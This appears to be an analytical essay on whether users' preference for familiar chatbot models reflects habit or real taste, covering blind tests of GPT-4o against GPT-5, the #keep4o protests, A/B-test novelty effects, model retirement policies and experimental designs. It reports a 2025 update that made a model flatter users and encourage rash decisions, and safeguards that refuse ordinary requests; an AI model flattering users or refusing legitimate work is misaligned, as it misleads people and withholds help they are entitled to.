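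Surge AI called this a "clear preference" for GPT-4o, which overstates it. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won about 52.7% of roughly 774 votes (48/(48 + 43)). If people liked the two models equally, the standard error of that share would be 0.5/√774, or about 1.8 percentage points, so the result is about 1.5 standard errors from an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 56%. With the same split, Surge AI would have needed about 1,300 votes, excluding ties, for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The true uncertainty is probably a little larger, because many evaluators judged more than one conversation.

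In the ranking formula, a 52.7% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.11 in s, or about 19 Elo points. If the two models were equally good and every evaluator was used to the old one, φ would be 0.11, well below the 0.3 in the leaderboard example. φ could be larger if GPT-5's answers were better.

An average close to 50% can also hide strong preferences on both sides, since the votes of people who wanted comfort could have cancelled out those of people who wanted a plan. One evaluator felt that GPT-4o had sensed the vulnerability behind a prompt, while GPT-5 had offered only useful advice. Another wanted practical help and disliked GPT-4o's emotional padding. Evaluators marked GPT-4o down for flattery in 9% of cases and GPT-5 in 2%. They found GPT-5 better at inviting further conversation, although its offers of help tended to follow the same formula.

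Some protesters complained that GPT-5 was less creative, but blind readers in one study preferred its short stories to GPT-4o's. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology compared stories that the two models had written from the same 20 premises. GPT-5's stories won 60.0% of votes when the model set its own level of reasoning effort and 62.9% when it used high effort. But across the whole study, which also included two DeepSeek models, pairs of readers agreed only 53.8% of the time, so other readers might have voted differently. Judgments of 500-word stories are also a poor guide to how well a model works as a writing partner over several months.

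Complaints about GPT-5 concerned more than one model, because ChatGPT switched automatically between a fast chat version and a slower reasoning version. In Scale AI's blind rankings, after style control, GPT-5 Chat tied for first while the reasoning version ranked between 14th and 21st, doing worse the more effort it spent on reasoning. Scale AI then asked people to write prompts to test the reasoning version. Excluding ties, it won only 31% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 45% against o3, two of the models that OpenAI had removed in August. Neither comparison included GPT-4o, and each had at most about 80 votes. Still, a user whose question went to the reasoning version could have had good reason to prefer an older model.

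The automatic switch also broke for part of the first day, and Altman admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some of the earliest complaints may therefore have accurately described a temporary problem.

An anonymous developer set up a website where anyone could compare GPT-4o with the chat version of GPT-5 over 5, 10 or 20 blind rounds. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. This evidence is anecdotal, because visitors chose whether to take the test and whether to post their results. People who had complained about GPT-5 but preferred it in the test might well have kept their results to themselves. The developer also told both models to write short answers without formatting, which made them harder to recognise but removed much of the expansive style that GPT-4o's supporters missed.

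### What the protesters wrote

Social media posts can show what protesters cared about, but not how many other users agreed with them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, collected from 6 to 14 August 2025 and written by only 381 accounts. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence on GPT-4o, such as a creative business that relied on it, and about 27% described attachment to it as a companion. Those figures include the 6% that described both. Almost 60% of posts fitted none of the study's ten categories, so most posts described neither dependence nor attachment.

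Lai also examined whether losing the choice of model turned personal complaints into demands about users' rights. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing the choice and 14.9% of posts that didn't. It appeared in 52% of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced". The language of grief and friendship showed no such pattern. These results fit the idea that compulsion made people angrier. However, someone who writes that OpenAI forced them to switch is already close to complaining about rights, so the two measures may partly capture the same attitude.

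The mix of motives also varied by language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, coded 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts but 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, though people who post about chatbots in the two languages may also differ in other ways.

Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and includes 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts. Wu sorted the posts into categories using GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute. About 40% of the usable posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and each post could count toward two categories.

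| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of the answers | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public value and ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history, including help with work | 11% |

Many protesters wanted more than the model's return. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called on OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% asked for access to GPT-4o. These percentages are provisional because Wu has so far reported reliability checks only for the coding of reasons, based on 200 posts.

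### Did newer models have less empathy?

Protesters often said that newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by running GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini five times each through 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. An AI judge scored the 2,100 answers. Average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o for recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but lower for avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

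The protesters may still have noticed a real difference. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the GPT-5 model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Keeman and Keeman also instructed every model to "be warm", which could have hidden differences in how warm the models were without that instruction. The median empathy score was 9 for all three, leaving little room for a better model to score higher. The judge was a product of Michael Keeman's company, and the researchers had not yet compared its scores with human experts' scores.

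More importantly, the judge scored how well an answer recognised and reflected a person's feelings. Even if GPT-5 did this as well as GPT-4o, a user could still miss GPT-4o's jokes, emoji and turns of phrase.

A second measurement favoured the newer model more strongly. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), GPT-4o averaged 8.57 for empathy and GPT-5.1 averaged 11.27. GPT-4o gave more advice and did less to encourage people to say more. This fits the view of Surge AI's evaluators that it tried to resolve emotional subjects in a single answer. But OpenAI had used the protesters' feedback to adjust GPT-5.1's personality, so the result is weaker evidence about the model they first complained about.

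### Four explanations

Status quo bias, a real preference for GPT-4o's persona, broken workflows and anger at losing the choice could each have led people to protest. The table shows what we would expect if each were the only cause.

| Explanation | Blind voters | New users | Users given notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo bias | No preference for GPT-4o | No preference for GPT-4o, and perhaps a slight one for the current default | Resist at first, but less as the new model becomes their usual one |
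| Real preference for the persona | Prefer GPT-4o, at least in personal conversations | Prefer GPT-4o if they want the same kind of conversation | Still object, unless a new model has a similar persona |
| Broken workflows | No preference | No objection | Object much less if they have time to adapt |
| Anger at losing the choice | No preference | Little objection | Object less to the surprise, but still object to losing the option |

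Familiarity bias makes the second row harder to interpret. Voters in a blind comparison who had used GPT-4o for a year might prefer its persona because they were used to it, whereas new users would not.

The blind tests make it unlikely that people in general have a large preference for GPT-4o, at least in short exchanges. They provide much less evidence about the protesters. If 5% of Surge AI's evaluators always chose GPT-4o and the rest split evenly, it would win 52.5% of decisive votes, almost exactly what Surge AI found. The group that still chose GPT-4o in January 2026 was probably a smaller share than this, so even a very strong preference among its members would hardly have affected the results. No published test seems to have recruited protesters for a blind comparison.

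No study described here compares people who had used GPT-4o with people who never had. Such a comparison would help to separate a real preference for the model's persona from familiarity with it.

OpenAI gave users no transition period in August and 15 days in February. If surprise had been the main cause of the protests, the second should have been smaller, but Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement. The comparison is imperfect because by February the movement was established and OpenAI was not offering to bring the model back. Fifteen days may also have seemed short to people who remembered Altman's promise of plenty of notice. Platformer had argued in August for at least several months.

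Research on AI companions suggests that how a model is withdrawn matters. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites an experiment in which warning users before an interaction ended reduced feelings of loss, particularly among strongly attached users. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that people who had ended the relationship themselves felt more closure.

Broken workflows probably explain more of the protest in August than in February. Paying users had access to both models for the six months in between, long enough to rework most prompts, and practical support was among the least common reasons in Wu's data. People whose work had suffered may have adapted and stopped posting. But some work is hard to move to another model. A novelist who relied on GPT-4o's voice needs a model with a similar voice, so for that person a broken workflow and a preference for the persona are the same complaint.

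Lai's and Wu's results suggest that anger at losing the choice was important. That anger would explain why protesters demanded accountability about as often as access, but not why the campaign formed around GPT-4o when OpenAI had removed seven other models at the same time. A real preference for GPT-4o's persona does explain that, and OpenAI accepted that some subscribers had one. Part of what they liked may have been flattery, which had led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. GPT-4o had also been the default for more than a year, so more people had had time to get used to it than to any of the other models.

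Status quo bias has the least direct support. Inertia cannot explain why anyone went back to GPT-4o after August, since doing nothing left them with GPT-5. Attachment to a previous choice could explain it, and so could loss aversion, if people minded losing GPT-4o's warmth more than they valued gaining GPT-5's accuracy. But both effects should have weakened over six months with GPT-5 as the default, and the protest grew.

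A more general dislike of change may still have played a part. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users complained that its replacement was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). GPT-4o's particular charm can't explain those complaints. Each new model might really be worse at something users value, but some users may object to any replacement.

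## How could the bias affect decisions to release or retire a model?

Complaints like those about GPT-5.6 reach a company after it has announced its decision. Before then, the company relies on tests with people who mostly already use its current model. Their habits can make a new model look either worse or better than it is.

### The evidence before a release

Habit can affect most of the evidence OpenAI reviews before it updates ChatGPT, except the automated tests. The experts who do the "vibe checks" spend a lot of time with each new model, so they know the model it would replace unusually well. In an A/B test of a popular product, nearly all participants will be existing users.

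| Evidence | How habit could affect it |
|---|---|
| Experts' impressions | They may spot a fault early, or dislike a harmless change |
| Side-by-side choices | People may favour the style they are used to |
| Thumbs up and down | People may judge the new model by a standard that the old one set |
| Amount of use | People may do less while they adjust, or more because they are confused |
| People who leave | Some may go before they have adjusted |
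| Complaints | People who relied on the old model have the most reason to write |

Suppose a company releases a new model only if it wins at least half of its side-by-side comparisons with the old one. If everyone in the test is used to the old model and φ is 0.1, the new model must be good enough to win 52.5% of neutral people's votes to meet that threshold. If φ is 0.3, it needs 57%. The rule would therefore block small improvements but not large ones.

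In 2025 OpenAI also planned an "alpha" phase for some releases, in which users could volunteer to try a model early. Volunteers probably enjoy change more than most people do, so their feedback may favor the new model.

### Reactions that wear off

Companies that run experiments on websites have long known that first reactions can mislead. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes two such effects seen at Microsoft. In a primacy effect, experienced users do worse with a change until they get used to it, which gives the old version an unfair advantage. In a novelty effect, people explore a feature because it is new, but soon lose interest if it isn't useful. Both terms now cover how much users like a change as well as how well they perform with it. *Novelty effects*, a guide from the testing software company Statsig, gives the example of Facebook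 users who at first disliked the switch from a chronological news feed to one ranked by an algorithm.

*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports a test on Microsoft's news page, msn.com. The new version replaced a button for the Outlook.com email site with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button next to it by 27%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. But the button's gain shrank rapidly each day. The researchers concluded that people were clicking out of habit, expecting their usual email page, and then trying the neighbouring button to see whether it still worked. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying more people.

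In this case, habit made the new version look better. The same could happen with a chatbot if people used to short answers had to send extra messages to get one. Kohavi and colleagues describe an even more misleading result from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A bug gave some users very poor search results, and those users made over 10% more searches and brought in over 30% more revenue. They had to search again, and the advertisements looked useful by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues prefer to count how often people come back, since satisfied users return.

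A second test by Sadeghi and colleagues shows a temporary loss of page views. About 300,000 people who had updated an application saw a special page about the changes, while a similar number saw the regular page with a small notice. Views of the regular page were 5.07% lower in the first group over the first three days. By the third week, the gap was 1.23% and no longer statistically significant. Much of the early loss occurred because the special page replaced the regular page the first time people opened the application. A company that ended the test after three days would still have greatly overestimated the lasting effect.

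### When a short test and a long one disagree

Suppose a company measures the share of rated answers that get a thumbs up. The old model scores a steady 80%. The new one is better and will eventually score 82%, but its unfamiliar style costs it 4 points in the first week, and that penalty halves every week. The new model's lead in week w is then

lead = 2 − 4 × 0.5^(w − 1)

The table also shows the reverse case, a worse model that pleases people at first.

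| Week | Better model with an unfamiliar style | Worse model with a novelty effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 points | +2.0 points |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 4 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 8 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Average of all eight weeks | +1.0 | −1.0 |

The company would reject the better model and approve the worse one after a one-week test, but do the opposite after an eight-week test. Chance would not explain the disagreement, because with 10,000 independent ratings a week in each group, the margin of error would be about 1.1 points for one week and 0.4 for all eight. Even the eight-week average understates the lasting difference by half, so the company should give more weight to the later weeks.

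The standard check is to plot the effect by the number of days since each person first got the new version, but a trend in that plot can mislead because only the keenest users reach a high number of days. People who dislike a model may also leave. If 80 of 100 users are satisfied and 5 of the other 20 quit, satisfaction among those who remain rises to 84% even though nobody has changed their mind.

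Sadeghi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by following the same people and comparing changes over time:

effect of getting used to the new version = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

T₁ and T₂ are the early and late averages for people with the new version, and C₁ and C₂ are those for people with the old one. In the first example, the new model's score rises from 78% to 82% while the old one's stays at 80%, so getting used to the new model raises its score by 4 points. The subtraction also removes any change that both groups share, such as a rise in standards like the one among Arena's voters.

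The formula can still give a wrong estimate if something else, such as the end of a school term, affects the two groups differently over time. Sadeghi and colleagues describe an older design that avoids this problem but takes more resources. The company holds back a third group and gives it the new model later, so that it can compare, on the same day, people who have had the model for eight weeks with people who have just received it.

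Another check is to look only at new users, who have no habits to unlearn. This works less well for ChatGPT, which OpenAI says 1 billion people use every week. Anyone who has never tried it is probably unusual and may be used to another company's assistant.

A reversal as clear as the one in the table is probably rare. Kohavi and colleagues could not find a single Microsoft experiment in which primacy or novelty effects turned a statistically significant result in one direction into a significant result in the other. Most of the trends that product teams noticed in the first days were due to chance. Even when a change has no effect, the first day's estimate has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% limits that apply after three weeks. A team that believes in its new model can easily mistake this random variation for proof that users are growing to like it.

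Most of those experiments changed one part of a page, but a new model changes every answer. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) lists big changes among those most prone to novelty effects, and found that most of the teams involved had not expected such an effect. Long tests also take up much of the time a model is in use. GPT-5.5 was in ChatGPT for less than six months, so an eight-week test would have taken up about a third of that time.

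A bad version can affect later tests too. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that gave a group of users a very poor experience. Three months later, the group's use had not fully recovered. If a company tested its next model on the same people, it could mistake their lingering annoyance for a dislike of that model.

### The update that users liked in testing

In the clearest published case of misleading user tests, the tests favored an April 2025 OpenAI update that made its model flatter users. The company finished releasing it on a Friday, and by Sunday feedback and early usage had revealed a problem. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

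Training was part of the cause. OpenAI had added users' thumbs up and down as a new reward signal, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and its A/B test also counted thumbs up and down. Because the model had been trained to win this kind of approval, its good result in the A/B test was hardly independent evidence that it was better.

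This may have been partly a novelty effect. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But OpenAI has not published day-by-day results, and a small test could have missed problems that became obvious among ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

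Whatever the reason, the error favoured the new model. A company that added a few points to every new model's score to offset users' supposed attachment to the old one would have been even more likely to release this update.

OpenAI has since promised to treat faults in personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. This promise covers a popular model with a fault, but it doesn't settle what the company should do with a safer model that users rate lower.

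### Safer models that users like less

People who enjoy flattery may see its removal as a loss. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT so that, among other changes, it would offer a correction when agreeing would not help. Someone used to agreement could find the new version cold or argumentative and give it a thumbs down for behavior OpenAI intended.

The benefits of such an update are much harder for users to see than a change of tone, which they would notice within a day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports an internal OpenAI test on medical, legal and financial questions, in which answers with a factual error were 68% less common with the updated Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. Suppose 10% of the older model's answers to such questions contain an error, which would make Sol's rate 3.2%, and each user asks one such question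 a week. Over an eight-week test, 43% of users would get no wrong answers from the older model, compared with 77% for Sol. Many of the users who did get a wrong answer wouldn't notice the error, since people tend to ask about things they don't know.

A longer test would solve only part of this problem. Ratings should recover if users dislike the new tone because they are used to the old one, but they may stay low however long the test runs if users like being flattered. The April 2025 test suggests that habit is not the whole explanation, because users liked the extra flattery before they could have got used to it. A company therefore has to measure flattery and factual errors directly and decide in advance how much approval it will give up to reduce them. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process after the April update.

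Users can still have valid complaints about a model that a company calls safer. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* acknowledges that GPT-5.6's safeguards against biological and cyber misuse can occasionally affect legitimate requests. If the model refuses a biology teacher's ordinary question, the teacher has lost something useful, and it would be a mistake to call the objection status quo bias.

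### Complaints that exposed a fault

The April 2025 update is also the best-documented case of justified complaints. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, users complained that the updated model had become too eager to please. If the company had waited several weeks for people to adjust, more users would have received answers that encouraged impulsive decisions or fed their anger.

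Complaints can reveal problems that don't show up in average ratings. Suppose an update makes 97% of users give a thumbs up 1 percentage point more often and the other 3% give one 10 points less often. The average still rises by about 0.7 points. If the 3% are people in distress whom the model is encouraging to act rashly, the most important result of the test would be missing from the average. Unlike a thumbs down, a written complaint also describes what went wrong.

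The speed of a protest is a poor guide to its cause. Users objected within days to the flattering update, which was faulty, and within a day to the removal of GPT-4o, when attachment, broken workflows and a technical fault were all involved. The content of the complaints is more useful. Staff can try to reproduce "It praised my plan to stop taking my medication" with both versions, but "it doesn't feel the same" gives them little to test. Companies still can't safely ignore vague complaints, because OpenAI's own testers were no more specific about their unease with the flattering update.

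### How companies retire models

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (Axios, 2026) quoted an early tester, the head of a chatbot company, who had "quickly started to go insane" after losing access to it. In late November, OpenAI set 23 December as GPT-5.6's retirement date in ChatGPT and made GPT-6.2 Sol the default, according to *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (Qué!, 2026). Users protested on X about losing their favourite model, and Blake quotes the reaction "this is painful".

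Most of these users had known GPT-5.6 for less than five months and its ChatGPT-tuned version for less than four, whereas GPT-4o had been the default for well over a year. Attachment may form quickly, which would fit Zajonc's finding that early exposures matter most. Or the protesters may have compared the two models and preferred the older one on its merits.

When GPT-6 arrived, ChatGPT moved paying users who had selected "Latest" to the new model but left those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name on the old one. The paying users who remained were therefore unusual in that they had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol at some point, although some may have stayed only because they never changed the setting. Their complaints probably overstate how much the average user minds losing the model, while the number of people still using it probably understates this, as with GPT-4o. A retirement decision based on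 either measure alone could be wrong.

OpenAI had assured users on its help page that the GPT-6 rollout "does not retire older selectable models". The retirement came with the next rollout. GPT-5.5 had been retired in a similar way. 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reported on 4 October that OpenAI would remove the model ten days later from ChatGPT, its business product ChatGPT Work and its coding tool Codex. OpenAI directed users to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. In both cases, OpenAI removed the old model once two newer generations were available. The article also says that newer models use more computation on each request, so a forced move can raise a customer's bill, which is a real cost of switching rather than a bias.

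Other companies give different amounts of notice before retiring a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises developers at least 60 days for publicly released models and advises them to test the replacement on their own tasks well before the deadline. For example, Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. GitHub (2026) gave about a month's notice before removing several models from Copilot, its coding assistant, but kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 for individuals who had paid for a year. DigitalOcean, a cloud hosting company, gives 14 days' notice and typically supports the two or three latest versions of a model.

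| Service | Notice before a model leaves |
|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | 14 days |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o, February 2026) | 15 days |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6) | About a month |
| GitHub Copilot | About a month |
| Anthropic's service for developers | At least 60 days |

A model can also disappear from one service months before its developer retires it. Copilot dropped Claude Opus 4.6 on 1 September 2026, while Anthropic plans to keep it running until at least February 2027.

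Advance notice reduces a temporary dislike of the new model only if people use the time to try it. In the earlier example, someone who switched on the day of the announcement would have lost three-quarters of the initial dislike after two weeks and nearly all of it after eight. Someone who kept using the old model until the last day would feel the full dislike after the deadline, however long the notice had been.

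Companies can also keep a popular model available after officially retiring it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but left it available to all paying users of its chat app, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users loved the model's character and that researchers found it interesting. Keeping the model available respects users' attachment without holding back newer models or requiring Anthropic to know whether the attachment comes from habit or taste. But the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models a company keeps running, and Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models. An old model also keeps its faults, so the case for keeping one that flatters users is weaker.

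Retiring a model also makes the bias harder to study. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons. According to Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, the company has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists, and it hopes to make past models available again. Until then, outside researchers who want to know whether people prefer a model for its answers or its familiarity have to run blind comparisons before it is retired, or rely on saved answers.

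## How can a bias toward the familiar be told apart from a real preference, and corrected?

A blind comparison shows which model's answers people prefer, but not whether past use shaped that preference. To find out, a researcher has to change what people are used to or ask them to imagine being used to something else.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord proposed the imaginary version in *The Reversal Test* (2006), for a debate about human enhancement. Many people believe that safely raising everyone's intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask these people whether lowering it would be good. Most would say no, which implies that today's level is better than anything slightly above or below it. When a quantity can take many values, usually only a few are better than those on either side, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. Anyone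 who rejects a change in both directions should therefore be able to explain why, and if they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer the status quo. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but converting the country might cost more than it is worth. A change could also bring a larger risk of harm than chance of benefit. Or some process may already have found the best value, as evolution probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these reasons justifies keeping human intelligence at its current level. Clarke (2016) objects that they overlooked another way to meet the burden of proof, and that their reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

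Their double reversal test accounts for the costs and risks of change. Suppose a chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and a permanent gene therapy can raise intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the chemical disappears, and intelligence will rise above its original level unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would poison the water again to prevent that. The outcome is the same as if everyone had taken the therapy without ever being poisoned, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

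A company could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot's warmth. Suppose a redesign of the app makes answers seem colder, so the company trains the model to be warmer. A year later it drops the redesign, and the answers seem warmer than ever. If users would not want the company to remove the extra warmth, adding it would probably have been an improvement even before the redesign.

Someone who wants an assistant to be neither warmer nor colder may still have a good reason, because developers adjust their models to what users like and may already have found the right level. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave British adults one of five versions of an open model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. People found a moderately warm version the most engaging. They may also prefer a moderate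 amount of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people rated a chatbot slightly less useful when its instructions made it support their initial views more strongly than usual.

The argument about rare peaks does not apply to a choice between two whole models, because they are not points on a scale. A researcher can still reverse the question by asking users of the new model whether they would want to switch to the old one. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of electricity customers in California that works this way. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and both chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred their current service and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their current service and 5.8% chose the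 first group's more reliable service.

If most users of each model refused to switch, they could not all be following the same ranking of the two. Status quo bias would be a likely cause, but people usually choose their assistant, so each group may already have the model that suits it. Both groups may also want to avoid the work of moving, so the question should specify that chat histories and prompts will move automatically. If only one group refuses, the result is easier to interpret, because both groups then favour the same model.

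### Three experiments

People may predict their own reactions badly, so experiments give better evidence than asking them. A researcher can change the names above the answers, the style of the answers, or the model people have been using.

| What the researcher changes | What a difference in choices would show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The names above the same two answers | The effect of knowing which model is which | Whether people also like the text because it is familiar |
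| The style of each answer | How much of the preference is for style rather than content | Whether people like the style because they are used to it |
| The model each person uses for several weeks | The effect of use on later choices | Whether people came to like the style or learned to read it faster |

In the first experiment, people choose between the same answers with true names, swapped names and no names. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between items from different sources, used a design that would also suit human raters. The researchers showed each pair four times, with the true and the swapped sources each in both orders. They also replaced mentions of the source in the text, because these could have exposed a false label.

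Suppose daily users of model A choose its answers 58% of the time with true names, 52% with no names and 46% with swapped names. The names shift the result by about 6 percentage points in either direction, and the other 2 points of A's lead over 50% come from the text. The researcher would repeat the test with daily users of model B. If they also favour answers labelled A, A probably has a better reputation. If they favour answers labelled B, each group is probably attached to its own assistant.

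The version without names is needed to show which of two labels caused a gap in ratings. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on judging fallacies, people gave an average overall rating of 3.90 to material labelled as human-written, 3.14 to material labelled as AI-written and 3.02 to material with no label. The human label raised ratings, and the AI label made no significant difference. Without the figure for unlabelled material, the AI label would seem to have lowered ratings.

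In the second experiment, the researcher rewrites A's answers in B's style and B's answers in A's, keeping the content the same. Suppose A's content wins 58% of the time in the original styles but 50% after the exchange. Content and style then each contributed about 4 of the 8 points by which A originally exceeded 50%. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) describes a simpler version with AI judges, in which another model rewrote both answers in the same style. In one case this reduced a measure of the judge's preference for its own answers from 18.7% to 7.2%, and in another from 8.4% to 5.9%.

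The judges still showed some preference for their own answers after the rewriting, perhaps because they also liked the content. But rewriting can accidentally change the content or add the rewriter's own habits, so the researcher should put the originals through the same process, asking the rewriter to keep their style. Even a perfect swap of styles would not show why A's users like its style, since they may have chosen A because they already liked it.

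### Assigning people to a model

To separate habit from taste, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use model A or model B for several weeks, then have everyone choose between unlabelled answers from the two. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in taste, occupation and earlier use of chatbots, so any difference in their choices larger than chance would produce must come from the weeks of use.

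Suppose people choose A 56% of the time after using A, and 48% of the time after using B. The effect of exposure is 8 percentage points, and the neutral preference for A is about 52%, halfway between the two. In the ranking formula, A's lead in strength is 0.08 and the familiarity term φ is 0.16.

The 52% estimate is correct only if using A and using B have equally strong effects. Adding a third group that used neither model could test this. If that group chose A 50% of the time, using A would have raised A's share by 6 points and using B would have lowered it by 2. The third group would also show whether using any assistant changes people's judgments. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of repeated conversations about relationships, found many effects on users whether or not the model personalised its answers.

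The required number of votes rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. For win rates near 50%, the number of independent votes needed in each group is roughly

n = 3.92 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups, written as a proportion. The formula gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 8 percentage points takes about 610 votes per group, and 3 points takes about 4,360. A 3-point effect would still matter on a close leaderboard, since it corresponds to a φ of about 0.06, or 10 Elo points.

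Votes by the same person are not fully independent. If each person votes m times and the correlation between their votes is ρ, researchers should multiply n, the number of votes needed per group, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 votes each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Detecting an 8-point difference would then take about 60 people per group, and detecting a 3-point difference about 425. Researchers should also include people who stopped using their assigned model, because those who disliked it most are probably the most likely to stop.

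### How close have researchers come?

Conlon and Schwardmann randomly assigned 1,510 people to short chats with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 about decisions such as how to invest money, without naming the model. After nearly every chat, they asked whether a later chat should use the same chatbot or a different one. People chose the same one 65% of the time. They chose to keep GPT-5.2 only 5 to 6 percentage points more often than GPT-4o.

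If people had known both models and chosen between them on merit, the share staying with GPT-5.2 and the share staying with GPT-4o would have added up to about 100%. They added up to about 130%. The chats lasted only about three minutes, which gave people little time to get used to a model's style, so the excess looks more like status quo bias than attachment to a familiar style. However, participants did not know which chatbot they would get if they asked for a different one, so a satisfied participant could sensibly have stayed to avoid the risk of getting a worse one.

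Kirk and colleagues tested a much longer exposure, with 2,028 participants talking to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. People thus seem to tire of a warm style and grow fonder of a cold one over time. But each participant rated only the version they used, so the ratings do not show whether a month with a cold model would lead someone to choose it over a warm one.

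In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had one group use a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant for three weeks. A separate group of 500 people had a short chat with each of the three styles, unlabelled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Offering the first group the same choice at the end of the three weeks would have come close to the full experiment.

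Other experiments also show that assigned use can change later behaviour. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". They then used the chatbot's word more often, even for new pictures and with no chatbot present. They may have adopted the word without liking it more.

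Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human listeners in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Talking to an AI about an emotional experience made people more willing to choose an AI in future, even if they had originally asked for a human. But only people who had asked for an AI rated its support above a human's. An experiment that assigns assistants might therefore miss some of the attachment people feel to one they chose themselves.

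### Correcting the data

The easiest improvement is to ask raters which assistants they use, how often and since when. *Mind the Style* (2026) describes research in which experienced chatbot users cared more about efficiency and clarity, while new users responded more to friendly language. Researchers could use the answers to check whether a result depends on who voted, but not to explain why, and people may misremember their use.

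With those records, a company can give each model's users equal total weight. Suppose 80% of the raters use B and 20% use A, and they vote as in the exposure example. Equal weighting raises A's overall win rate from 49.6% to 52%. It also makes the result less precise, because 1,000 weighted votes carry about as much information as 640 unweighted ones. Adding φ to the ranking formula serves the same purpose as this weighting.

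Balancing the groups is right only if using the models caused the difference between them. If B's users chose B because they had always liked its style, 49.6% is the better estimate of what the public prefers, and equal weights would give a minority's taste too much influence. A randomised experiment could estimate how much of φ comes from use alone. The company could then remove that part and leave real differences in taste in the data.

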